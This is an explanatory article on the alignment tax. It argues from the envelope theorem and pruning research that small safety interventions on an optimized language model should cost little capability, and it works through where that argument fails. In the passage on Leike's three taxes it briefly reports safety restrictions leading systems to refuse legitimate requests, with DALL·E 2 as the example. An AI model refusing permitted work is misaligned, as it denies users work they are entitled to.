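# Why small safety interventions on an optimized model should cost little capability

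## What is the argument, and what terms does it use?

An alignment tax is the skill, computing power, money or time that a developer gives up to make an AI model safer. A developer who expects a large tax has a reason to skip the safety work. An argument from calculus, long familiar to economists, implies that the loss of skill should be very small if the change to the model is small. Training has already brought the model to a high point in performance on its tasks, and performance changes little near a peak, just as the ground is almost level near the top of a hill. The same small change can still make the model's behaviour meaningfully safer.

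### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a text and returns a probability for each word (or piece of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. To train the model, developers run it on text and compute a loss, a single number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. They then use calculus to compute the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The training program adjusts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times on new text. Where the gradient is zero, it gives no direction in which to adjust the parameters.

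Pre-training trains a language model on a broad mass of text. One or more rounds of post-training follow, and *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats safety work as part of this later stage. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, lists the steps of post-training in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. People write example answers, and the language model learns to imitate them. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

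Developers increasingly use post-training to improve models' capabilities as well as their safety, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international report of that name. A released model has therefore been optimized for several objectives in turn, and anyone who claims it is at an optimum has to say which objective they mean.

### Capability and the alignment tax

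Capability means how well a model does the tasks people use it for, measured by a stated score or loss. The measure has to be stated because the same change can improve next-word loss and reduce the share of mathematics problems solved, or the reverse.

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The talk went online that October as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), and the researcher Rohin Shah defined the term in a comment there as "extra technical cost for safety". Yudkowsky had earlier made a related guess about development time in the 2017 page *Aligning adds time*, now on the Alignment Forum. The page proposes that a careful project would need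 at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, to build an aligned advanced AI than a project cutting every corner would need to build an unaligned one.

The entry on the alignment tax at LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, describes the two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, while at the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all of its performance. Christiano gives two responses to a tax between these extremes, which are to find the will to accept it and to reduce it. The argument about small steps bears mostly on the first, since a small tax takes little will to accept.

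Leike divides the tax into three parts. A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned baseline. Development taxes are the effort and expense of the alignment work, and time-to-deployment taxes are the delay it causes. Performance taxes include the refusal of legitimate requests. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose safety restrictions made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Leike also proposes measuring lost performance by how much extra computing at the time of use would restore the old score. If the safer model has to produce two answers every time and keep the better one to match that score, the tax is 100%.

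The argument from the hilltop concerns the performance tax alone. Nothing in it makes human labelling cheaper or shortens a round of testing.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses the simplest definition of the performance tax, which is the score before safety training minus the score after it. The tax can be negative, since Leike notes that alignment training sometimes raises scores on standard benchmarks. Such gains help the developer, but they complicate the argument because a score that a small change can raise was not already at its maximum.

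### What steering, safety fine-tuning and filtering change

Safety interventions act on different parts of the system, so a "small step" means something different for each.

Steering changes a language model's activations and leaves its parameters unchanged. The model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations, which the next layer takes as input. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Researchers record the activations on examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour and extract a direction that separates the two, for instance by taking the average difference. They scale this vector to length one, multiply it by a coefficient and add it to the activations at chosen layers while the model runs. Steering is the clearest case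 for the argument because the coefficient is the size of the step, and an operator can raise it, lower it or make it negative.

Safety fine-tuning changes the model's parameters through further training on examples or rewards that favour safe behaviour. The size of this change is harder to determine, because a developer chooses the data and the length of training and finds out only afterwards how much the model has changed.

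Filtering covers two different practices. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns from it, or they can use a classifier (a program that sorts text into allowed and forbidden) to check the model's inputs or outputs. A classifier does not change the model itself, so it is unclear whether the hilltop analogy applies to it.

Developers seldom rely on a single safety measure. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes them as adopting "defence-in-depth", with safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that if one fails, less harm results. A developer therefore wants to know more than how much capability is lost to one small intervention.

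### Hilltops, slopes and the length of a step

Suppose a walker at the summit of a smooth, rounded hill drops one centimetre by walking one metre. Walking two metres would take the walker down about four centimetres, and walking half a metre about a quarter of a centimetre. This loss is a second-order effect, meaning that it changes with the square of the distance. A second walker, partway up a steady slope, climbs ten centimetres with each metre. This gain is a first-order effect, meaning that it is proportional to the distance. As the steps get shorter, the gain becomes larger relative to the loss. With a step of ten centimetres, the walker on the slope gains one centimetre, while the walker on the summit loses a tenth of a millimetre.

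How much height a walker loses by stepping away from a summit depends on curvature, which is how sharply the ground falls away in a given direction. A long ridge curves slightly along its crest and severely across it, so the walker can lose very different amounts of height in two steps of equal length. A model can change in as many independent directions as it has parameters, so calling a change "small" means little unless its direction is specified as well as its distance.

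KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over the possible outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's two probabilities, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. Because it depends only on the model's outputs, it can be used to compare very different interventions. If a model gives two possible next words a probability of 50% each, moving them to 51% and 49% produces a KL divergence of about 0.0002. Moving them to 52% and 48% produces about 0.0008, so doubling the change roughly quadruples the divergence. Some forms of fine-tuning include a penalty on KL divergence to keep the model near its starting point.

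In that example, as elsewhere, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance for small moves, whether or not the model starts at peak capability. A small KL divergence means that the model's outputs have changed little, but it does not establish that capability was at its peak or that the loss of capability also grows with the square of the distance.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms the reasoning can go in order, each step with the premise it needs.

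1. The model sits at an optimum of capability, a setting from which no small change improves the stated score. The premise is that training ran all the way to the top, and that the hill it climbed was the capability people now care about.
2. At an optimum the gradient of capability is zero. If the ground sloped in any direction, a small step uphill would improve the score, and the model would not have been at the top. This needs capability to vary smoothly, without cliffs, and it needs room to move both ways.
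3. A small step away from the optimum therefore costs only a second-order amount of capability. "Small" carries the weight here: the step has to be short enough, and the curvature in its direction mild enough, for the square to stay tiny.
4. Training did not maximise safety, so safety still has a slope at that point, and the same step can raise it at first order. The premise is that safety is a different quantity from the one training maximised, and that it responds to small steps.
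5. Small interventions are therefore cheap for what they buy. This assumes that the developer makes one such change and not dozens, and that the capability score captures the costs that matter.

In a hypothetical example, a full step raises a safety score by 10 points and lowers capability by 1 point. Half the step raises safety by 5 points and lowers capability by 0.25 points, and a tenth of the step raises safety by 1 point and lowers capability by 0.01 points. As the step shrinks, the ratio of safety gained to capability lost rises from 10 to 20 to 100. The safety gain also shrinks, so the argument supports modest gains with very little capability loss but doesn't cover large gains.

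Step 4 has a problem when applied to models already on the market, because their developers have trained them for safety as well as capability. If training has maximised a weighted sum of the two, the model is at the maximum of that sum, not of capability alone. At that point the weighted slopes cancel, so a small further gain in safety, multiplied by its weight, is matched by an equal first-order loss in capability. The more weight safety had in training, the more capability is lost for each further unit of safety. The argument is therefore strongest for a model that has had no safety training.

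### Where the pieces come from

The argument has no standard name or recognised author in AI safety. Its mathematical core is the envelope theorem, a result about optima that economists use routinely. For example, a monopolist who has set the most profitable price loses almost no profit by cutting it slightly, while buyers gain in proportion to the cut. Several works on language models contain parts of the argument.

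The closest study is by Wolf and colleagues. They prove, under stated assumptions, that alignment rises in proportion to the length of the steering vector over a certain range, while helpfulness, which they define as the probability of a correct answer, falls with the square of the length. They conclude that weak steering is efficient, which is similar to step 5, but they derive the square differently. They assume that a steering vector acts as random noise on questions unrelated to the behaviour it targets, raising the scores of some candidate answers and lowering others. The effects proportional to the vector's length roughly cancel, leaving a loss that grows with the square of the length. This derivation doesn't require the model to be at an optimum, but it does require the noise to be random, an assumption that would fail for any skill that the steering direction systematically helps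 or harms.

*ASCENT* (2026) supports step 4. It is a fine-tuning method that first adjusts a model's parameters for safety and then trains the model on a particular task. It treats the change in safety from a small parameter update as first-order and derives the update that maximizes this change within a fixed budget. Researchers therefore already design for a safety gain proportional to the size of the update.

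*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) states the argument more fully. In its proposition, safety improves in proportion to the size of the step, and the change in general capability has two terms. The first-order term depends on how far the safety direction overlaps with the gradient of capability, and the second-order term comes from curvature. The method keeps the first-order term small by choosing which neurons to adjust. If the model were at an optimum, as the first premise assumes, the gradient would be zero and this term would vanish whichever neurons were adjusted.

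*Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) makes a related economic argument for low alignment taxes, pointing out that some capabilities have no buyers. An AI that plans billions of years ahead is worth no more to a customer today than one with a far shorter horizon, so constraining that ability sacrifices almost no commercial value. This argument applies to large constraints as well as small ones, but only when the capability is commercially worthless.

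Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, takes the opposite view of the first-order term, that capability rises or falls in proportion to the step. Young objects that researchers had used "alignment tax" without defining it mathematically, and supplies a definition based on the angle between two directions in a model's activations, one for safety and one for capability. The tax is zero when the directions are at right angles, and safety and capability change one for one when they coincide. Young defines the capability direction as the gradient of capability divided by its length. At an exact optimum the gradient is zero and this direction is undefined, so the two accounts cannot both describe the same model at the same point.

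## What does the envelope theorem say, and how does it apply to a trained model?

When a person has made the best available choice and circumstances then change slightly, the envelope theorem gives the rate at which the best attainable result changes. That rate does not depend on how the person revises the choice. The hilltop argument relies on a different fact, that a small deviation from the best choice worsens the result very little. The two are easy to confuse because their usual proofs both start from a zero gradient, but they hold under different conditions. Steering a model involves only the fact about small deviations, while retraining it with a safety objective involves both.

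### The theorem and two proofs

Osborne's *Mathematical methods for economic theory* introduces the theorem with a firm that turns x units of an input into f(x) units of output. The firm sells output at price p per unit and buys input at cost c per unit, so its profit is pf(x) − cx. At the most profitable amount of input, a little more input would bring in as much as it costs. If the price of output then rises slightly, the firm earns more on everything it already sells, and it also buys more input to expand. The expansion adds nothing to the first-order change in profit, because the extra revenue only covers the cost of the extra input. A bakery that sells 1,000 loaves a day therefore gains about $10 a day from a one-cent rise in the price of bread, and we can calculate this without knowing how much more flour it will buy.

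In general, let f(x, r) be the result of choice x in circumstances r. Let x\*(r) be the best choice, and let V(r) = f(x\*(r), r) be the best attainable result. By the chain rule of calculus,

dV/dr = (∂f/∂x)(dx\*/dr) + ∂f/∂r

where ∂ marks a rate of change with everything else fixed. If f is smooth and x\* is an interior optimum, meaning that x has room to move in either direction, then ∂f/∂x is zero and the product vanishes. What remains is the theorem, dV/dr = ∂f/∂r. With many choice variables the chain rule produces one such product for each variable, and at an interior optimum every one of them is zero. The proof is the same for a firm with one input and a language model with billions of parameters.

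This proof assumes that the best choice changes smoothly as circumstances change. Osborne also gives a proof without that assumption. If we keep the choice x\*(r) that is best in the present circumstances r while the circumstances change to s, the result f(x\*(r), s) cannot exceed V(s), the best result available in s. The two are equal when s = r, so the difference f(x\*(r), s) − V(s) reaches its maximum, zero, at s = r. If both terms have a slope there, the slopes must be equal, which is what the theorem states.

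This argument doesn't use a derivative in x, so the choices don't have to lie on a continuous scale. *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Milgrom and Segal, 2002) shows that the formula holds for any set of choices, wherever V has a derivative. *The converse envelope theorem* (Sinander, 2019) proves a result in the other direction, also without restricting the set of choices. It shows that the envelope formula is equivalent to a first-order condition, which roughly means that small changes of choice bring no first-order gain.

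### Small wrong choices

In *Classical Envelope Theorem*, Border works through the function f(x, p) = p − (x − p)² + 1, where x is the choice and p is the circumstance. The best choice is x = p, which gives the best result, V(p) = p + 1. Plotted against p, each fixed x gives a curve, and V is a straight line that touches every curve from above, hence the name "envelope".

Suppose p and x are both 1, so the result is 2. If p rises to 1.1, the best attainable result rises to 2.1, but leaving x at 1 gives 2.09. The envelope theorem predicts the rise of 0.1, and the shortfall of 0.01 comes from not adjusting x. If p rises to 1.2 instead, the best attainable result rises by 0.2, twice as much, but the shortfall is 0.04, four times as much.

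The Taylor series explains why the shortfall grows this way. After a small step d, a smooth function is approximately its starting value, plus the slope times d, plus half the second derivative times d². At an interior optimum the slope is zero, so the shortfall is about half the size of the second derivative times d².

The argument that small changes in x barely reduce the result requires smoothness in x and an interior optimum, although the envelope theorem requires neither. Suppose the result is rx, where x can be anything from 0 to 1 and r is 2. The best choice is x = 1, the edge of the range. The best attainable result is V(r) = r, which rises at rate 1 as r increases, as the theorem requires. But cutting x to 0.9 lowers the result by 0.2, and cutting it to 0.8 lowers it by 0.4, so the loss is proportional to the size of the cut. The generality that Milgrom and Segal established for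 the envelope formula therefore does not show that small safety interventions sacrifice little capability.

### Steering and retraining

When an operator steers a model, nobody looks for a new optimum, so the relevant fact is the one about wrong choices.

That fact covers only the variables that training has set. Adding a fixed vector to the activations at some layer has the same effect as changing a bias, a parameter that adds a constant to each activation. If the network has biases there and training has brought them to an interior optimum, capability has zero slope in the direction of the added vector. Some language models have no biases there, so the argument must also assume that changing their existing parameters could have produced nearly the same shift.

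Retraining is different because the developer changes the objective and optimizes again. Write C for the capability score, S for the safety score and w for the weight the developer places on safety, so that the new objective is C + wS. Here w is the circumstance and the parameters are the choice. Since w enters the objective only by multiplying S, the envelope theorem gives dV/dw = S, the safety score of the retrained model. Differentiating C + wS directly gives dV/dw = dC/dw + w(dS/dw) + S. The two expressions have to agree, so

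dC/dw = −w(dS/dw).

One more point of safety therefore lowers capability by w points at the margin. This holds for any smooth C and S if retraining reaches the optimum of the combined objective and that optimum shifts smoothly with w. The fact about wrong choices also applies to the total loss of capability, because the retrained model is a small step away from the model with the highest capability.

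### The price of safety

Let d be the list of changes to all the parameters, g the gradient of safety, and A the curvature matrix, a square table of numbers that describes how sharply capability falls away in every direction. Near an optimum of capability, the step d lowers capability by ½d'Ad, where d'Ad is the curvature in the direction of the step times the square of the step's length. The step raises safety by g'd, which is the sum of each parameter's change times the slope of safety in that parameter.

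The developer maximizes the weighted gain minus the cost, w(g'd) − ½d'Ad. Setting the gradient of this expression to zero gives Ad = wg, so the best step is d = wA⁻¹g, where A⁻¹ is the inverse of A. Substituting that step back in gives

safety gain: G = wK

capability cost: ½w²K = G²/2K

with K = g'A⁻¹g. K is large when safety responds strongly in directions where capability is nearly flat. Doubling K halves the cost of any given gain. If safety has a slope in some direction where capability has no curvature at all, K is infinite and the formula makes safety free, in which case the terms that the Taylor approximation left out determine the cost.

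Take a model with one adjustable parameter x, a capability score of C = 80 − 50x² and a safety score of S = 40 + 30x. Training for capability alone sets x to zero. The curvature of C is 100 and the slope of S is 30, so K = 30²/100 = 9.

| Step x | Safety gained | Capability lost | Capability lost per point of safety | Price of the next small gain, per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
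| 0.2 | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 12.5 | 0.83 | 1.67 |

The formula reproduces the third column; for a gain of 6 it gives 36/18 = 2. The next small gain in safety loses w points of capability per point of safety, which is always twice the average loss per point so far. If a point of capability is worth as much as a point of safety, any safety gained beyond a step of 0.5 is worth less than the capability lost, even though the average loss at that step still looks tolerable.

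*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a blog post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes two ways to get more safety from a developer who trades it against usefulness. One is better safety techniques, which give more safety for the same loss of usefulness and raise K in the formula. The other is a larger safety budget, which means the developer will give up more usefulness and raises w. The post also describes where this model fails. A developer under pressure from regulators, staff or the public may adopt whatever measures satisfy them, which may not be the ones that give the most safety for the usefulness lost. Such a developer could lose considerably more usefulness than G²/2K, the smallest possible loss for a safety gain G.

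In Young's geometric account, by contrast, capability changes in proportion to the step. Young limits the length of the step to a budget B, which comes from a penalty on KL divergence. A developer who holds capability fixed can then gain B sin α in safety, where α is the angle between the safety and capability directions. At 60 degrees, that is 87% of what the developer could gain by ignoring capability. KL divergence grows with the square of a small step, so the squared term in Young's account sets the budget, while in the flat-optimum account it is the loss of capability. The two terms are the same if capability means next-word loss and the model's probabilities match those of the text exactly. In that case capability has no slope to trade against safety, and the rise in loss after a small step equals the KL divergence from the original model.

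### When a safety floor already binds

A developer may prefer to set a minimum safety score s and look for the most capable model that meets it. The standard method is to find the optimum of C + λ(S − s), choosing the Lagrange multiplier λ so that the solution meets the minimum. Osborne and Border extend the envelope theorem to constrained problems, which here gives dV/ds = −λ. Raising the minimum by a small amount lowers the best attainable capability by about λ times that amount. Economists call λ the shadow price. In Osborne's example of a shopper on a fixed budget, it is the extra satisfaction the shopper would get from a little more money.

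In the one-parameter example, a floor of 35 has no effect because the model already scores 40, so λ is zero. Above 40 the floor binds, and λ = G/K, which equals the weight w. The multiplier rises steadily from zero to 0.33 at a floor of 43 and 0.67 at a floor of 46. Raising the floor from 40 to 41 lowers capability by about 0.06 points. Raising it from 46 to 47 lowers capability by about 0.72 points, 13 times as much for the same improvement.

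Once the safety floor binds, raising safety from 46 to 46.5 lowers capability by about 0.35 points, roughly half the loss from going to 47. From 40, a half-point increase in safety lowers capability by only a quarter as much as a full-point increase. A developer who has already trained a model to meet a safety standard is in the same position as the developer at 46.

### Letting the other parameters readjust

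The cost also depends on how much of the model is free to change. Economists call the underlying result the Le Chatelier principle, after the nineteenth-century French scientist who stated a version of it for physical systems. The economist Paul Samuelson worked out a precise form and explained it in his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), using a balloon and a firm as examples. Under the same increase in pressure, a balloon shrinks less if insulation traps its heat than if it can return to room temperature. Similarly, a firm that employs workers on land hires less labour when wages rise. It cuts labour by at least as much, and usually more, if it can also change how much land it uses. Samuelson points out that this is true whether land and labour are substitutes or complements.

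For a trained model, the weight w on safety corresponds to the wage, and the safety gain corresponds to the response. Suppose we add a second parameter y to the one-parameter model, so that C = 80 − 50x² − ½y² and S = 40 + 30x + 3y. Safety responds only a tenth as strongly to y as to x, but capability is a hundred times flatter in y. Each parameter therefore contributes 9 to K, which rises to 18, and the developer gains twice as much safety at any given w. When only x could change, a 6-point safety gain lowered capability by 2 points. Now it can lower capability by as little as 1 point, if x rises by 0.1 and y by 1.

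Freeing more parameters can never lower K, since the developer could always leave the new ones where they were. To second order, letting the rest of the network readjust therefore either reduces the capability lost for a given safety gain or leaves it unchanged, as long as the readjustment preserves the gain. Steering with frozen parameters forgoes any such reduction. The loss also depends on the direction of the step. In the two-parameter model, a step along the safety gradient that raises safety by 6 lowers capability by 1.96 points, almost twice the minimum, because it lies almost entirely along x, the direction in which capability curves sharply.

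In real retraining, parameters are rarely either frozen or completely free to change. *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the Le Chatelier principle (2022)* extends the principle to adjustments that are possible but costly. Its main assumption about the costs is that they are monotone, meaning a larger adjustment never costs less than a smaller one. Samuelson's version is the special case in which adjusting each variable is either costless or prohibitively costly.

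### Optimal Brain Damage and its successors

Around 1990, researchers used the same reasoning to make neural networks smaller. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla asked which parameters of a trained network they could delete with the least harm. Deleting a parameter means setting it to zero, so the change is as large as the parameter itself. They wrote the network's error as a Taylor series and dropped the gradient term, assuming that training had converged to a local minimum. They also ignored interactions between deleted parameters and all terms above second order. The predicted increase in error from deleting a parameter of size u was then hu²/2, where h is the curvature of the error in that parameter.

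Le Cun and colleagues tested the prediction on a network with 2,578 parameters that read handwritten zip-code digits. The predicted rise in error matched the actual rise well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that the two diverged, which they attributed to the interactions and higher-order terms they had left out. Retraining after the deletions kept performance almost the same until they had deleted about 1,500 parameters. Deleting parameters at random did so much damage that they could not show the results on the same graph, so limiting the damage depended heavily on choosing flat directions.

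They also removed an entire layer from an older and larger digit reader. Its squared error on the training data rose tenfold, but it misclassified fewer test digits than before. This matters for measuring capability, because a model at an optimum of its training error can evidently be some way from an optimum of the score its users care about.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, soon added the readjustment. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes one parameter and changes all the others to compensate. The predicted increase in error is u²/(2[H⁻¹]), where [H⁻¹] is the deleted parameter's diagonal entry in the inverse curvature matrix. This is G²/2K with the goal changed from a gain in safety to the deletion of one parameter. As the Le Chatelier principle implies, the increase is never larger than it would be for the same deletion without readjustment.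 On one standard test problem, Hassibi and Stork cut a network from 58 parameters to 14 without retraining, and its output was still correct on every test case. They also found strong interactions between parameters in every problem they examined, so the increase in error from deleting two parameters together could be quite different from the sum of the separate increases.

Later researchers kept the squared term but were less sure about dropping the gradient. *WoodFisher (2020)* restored the gradient and got better pruning results, even on a fully trained image classifier. *The LLM Surgeon (2023)* first assumes the gradient is zero, then adds corrections for when it is not. *Scalable iterative pruning of large language and vision models (2024)* also reports better results with the gradient included. In safety training, *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* removes the part of each safety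 update that lies along the gradients of general capability, which would be unnecessary if those gradients were zero.

*Thanos (2025)*, a pruning method for language models, still justifies a zero gradient by saying that the model is well trained. It hardly needs this assumption, because it measures damage by the squared change in a layer's output. That measure is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero even for a badly trained model.

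Even if training ends at an exact optimum, the gradient can reappear once someone starts changing the model. In *First-Order Error Matters*, Zheng, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its parameters with fewer digits. GPTQ, a widely used method, rounds the parameters one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate, ignoring the gradient throughout. But each adjustment moves the remaining columns further from their trained values, and the gradient can be too large to ignore by the time they are rounded. When Zheng and colleagues restored the gradient term, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model compressed to 3 bits per parameter scored 74.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 51.7% under GPTQ and 78.6% before compression.

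## Is a trained model at an optimum of capability?

A finished language model is rarely at an exact optimum of the capability its users care about. Developers usually stop training while the loss is still falling. The loss is also an average over many kinds of text, so it can be flat where the loss on one kind of text is steep. Post-training then optimizes a score minus a penalty, which peaks at a different point from the score alone. In each case, a small safety intervention can raise or lower capability in proportion to the intervention's size.

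### Stopping before the bottom

Training a model takes computing power roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best split, and concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same computing power.

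"Compute-optimal" describes this split between size and text. It doesn't mean that the parameters have reached a minimum of the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues agree with earlier work that a developer on a budget should not train a large model to its lowest possible loss. Their formula for the final loss has a separate term for the shortfall. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in the original fit and re-estimated it as

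loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The first term is the loss of a perfect predictor, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The second comes from the model's limited size. The third is there because the model, in Hoffmann and colleagues' words, "is not trained to convergence".

For Chinchilla the second term is about 0.081 and the third about 0.075, so unfinished training accounts for almost half of the loss that a developer could in principle remove. The two terms are close because Chinchilla's developers chose the best split of computing power between model size and training text. At that split, moving a little computing power from size to text leaves the loss essentially unchanged, which makes the two terms nearly equal when their exponents are nearly equal.

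Developers now train small models for much longer. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) collected published figures for 257 base models and found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter among ordinary (dense) models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. By the formula above, the third term for a 7-billion-parameter model falls from about 0.175 at 20 tokens per parameter to about 0.041 at 1,040, and its share of the removable loss falls from half to less than a fifth. These figures extrapolate well beyond the data the formula was fitted to, but they suggest that the first premise is closer to the truth for a small recent model than it was for Chinchilla.

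### What a leftover slope does to the cost

In the one-parameter model from the previous section, capability was 80 − 50x², which peaks at x = 0, and safety rose with x. If training stops at x = 0.02 or x = −0.02 instead, capability is 79.98, a shortfall too small for any benchmark to detect.

| Safety step | Capability change from x = 0 | From x = 0.02 | From x = −0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.005 | −0.025 | +0.015 |
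| 0.04 | −0.08 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

For the smallest step, the undetectable shortfall makes the loss of capability five times as large, or turns it into a gain. It matters much less for the largest step. A leftover gradient therefore weakens the argument most for very small steps, where it was supposed to be strongest. Starting from x = 0.02, the capability lost per point of safety levels off at about 0.07 points as the step shrinks, instead of falling to zero.

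The amounts are still small, and their size is limited. Let e be the capability the model could still gain by climbing to its nearby peak, and q the capability the safety step would remove if it started from that peak. As long as the second-order approximation holds, the actual loss lies between q − 2√(eq) and q + 2√(eq), regardless of the step's direction or the number of parameters. If e is 0.02 and q is 0.005, the upper limit is 0.025, as in the table. Where the loss falls in this range depends on how much the safety direction overlaps with the leftover gradient. Developers don't choose safety directions at random, so the overlap may be larger than the tiny overlap expected from a random direction among billions.

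### Gradients at the end of training

A training run normally ends after a planned number of steps. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, falls to a low value over those steps, and the parameters then stop moving whether or not the gradient is zero.

The size of the true gradient at that point is hard to measure. Training programs estimate it from small batches of text. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) points out that noise dominates these estimates in language models, so their length stays above zero even near a minimum. In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) reduced the noise by averaging over batches of 100,000. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters for a million steps, and the length of its gradient hardly fell although the loss kept improving. The gradient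 of an image classifier grew during training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The gradient did shrink for the language model BERT and on a smaller image collection, at least with the optimizers that worked well.

A large gradient does not by itself mean that a model is far from an optimum. Defazio trained a 120-million-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, and the size of the gradient more than doubled near the end. Defazio traced the rise to an interaction between the falling learning rate and weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every update. Many layers of a network rescale their inputs to a standard size, so halving all the parameters just before such a layer leaves the output unchanged. It also doubles the gradient for those parameters, because a step of a given length is now twice as large relative to them. Correcting the weight decay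 removed most of the rise. It also lowered the final loss, so the original run had not reached the lowest loss available to it.

Weight decay can rule out a point of zero gradient. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves this for networks with certain scale-free parameters. Shrinking those parameters always reduces the decay penalty, so the full training objective always has a slope. That slope doesn't matter here, because moving along it doesn't change the model's outputs. It is more relevant that training often doesn't settle. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) removed the noise from training by computing the gradient on all the training data at once. The sharpest curvature rose until it was just above the level at which the training steps begin to overshoot. From then on,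 the loss went up and down over short periods but fell over long ones.

The evidence suggests that a trained model is near a low point in its loss, with some slope left, rather than at an optimum. None of these experiments measured how much the remaining gradient overlaps with a safety direction, and that overlap determines the first-order change in capability.

### Why an average can hide a steep loss

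Suppose training did reach the exact minimum of its loss. That loss is an average over code, recipes, chemistry, Portuguese and everything else in the data. If two tasks share one parameter x and have losses (x − 1)² and (x + 1)², the first task is best at x = 1 and the second at x = −1. The average loss is x² + 1, which is lowest at x = 0, where neither task is at its own minimum.

A safety intervention that moves x to 0.1 raises the average loss from 1 to 1.01. The first task's loss falls from 1 to 0.81, while the second task's loss rises from 1 to 1.21, an increase 21 times as large as the increase in the average. With half the step, the average rises by only 0.0025, but the second task's loss still rises by about 0.10. The average behaves as the hilltop argument predicts, but someone who uses the model only for the second task sees a first-order increase in loss.

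At the minimum of an average loss, the gradients of the separate tasks cancel when weighted by their share of the data, but the individual gradients need not be zero. A rare task can have a steep slope there because it has little influence on where the minimum lies. If one task makes up 1% of the data and everything else 99%, the gradient of the rare task can be 99 times as long as that of the rest. Specialist skills are therefore the most likely to suffer a first-order loss of capability that a broad average would miss. The mix of training data does affect performance in practice, as *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports.

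The two tasks in the example conflict because they share a parameter. If the second task had its own parameter y, training could set x to 1 and y to −1, and each task's loss would be at its minimum, with zero slope. A model with more parameters should have less of this conflict, but probably still some.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* provides some direct evidence that capabilities have separate slopes in finished models. In its experiments, removing one capability's gradient from the safety updates protected mainly that capability. Ordinary safety training with preference pairs cut a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 3.33% to 1.57%. The score after training was 3.17% when the truthfulness gradient was removed from the updates, but 1.94% when only the helpfulness gradient was removed.

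But another result from the same experiments suggests that much of the slope was absent before safety training. When the researchers computed the protected directions once, before that training, and never updated them, SimpleQA fell to 1.50%, no better than without protection. When they updated the directions every five steps, it stayed at 3.35%. The gradients that mattered for this test seem to have appeared, or at least changed direction, during training. These scores are all very low, though, so the results differ by only a small number of questions.

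The same intervention can raise a model's score on one subject and lower it on another. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), increasing alignment strength raised another Qwen model's truthfulness score by about 5 points but lowered its scores on broad knowledge by 2 and school mathematics by 17. An average of the three scores would hide most of these differences.

### When the score is not the objective

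The gap between score and objective is easiest to calculate for post-training. Training against a reward model commonly includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, called the reference. Write r for the score of an answer, p for the reference's probabilities and π for the probabilities that the trained model gives to possible answers. A model that gives such probabilities is called a policy. The objective is

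J(π) = E[r] − t·KL(π‖p)

where E[r] is the expected score under π and t sets the strength of the penalty.

The best policy, q, multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/t) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes it as a tilted version of the reference, because it shifts probability smoothly towards answers with high scores. Substituting q into the definition of KL divergence gives an identity that *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) states as a lemma:

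J(π) = constant − t·KL(π‖q)

The divergence is positive unless the two policies are the same, so q is the optimum. Any other policy scores lower than q by exactly t times its divergence from q.

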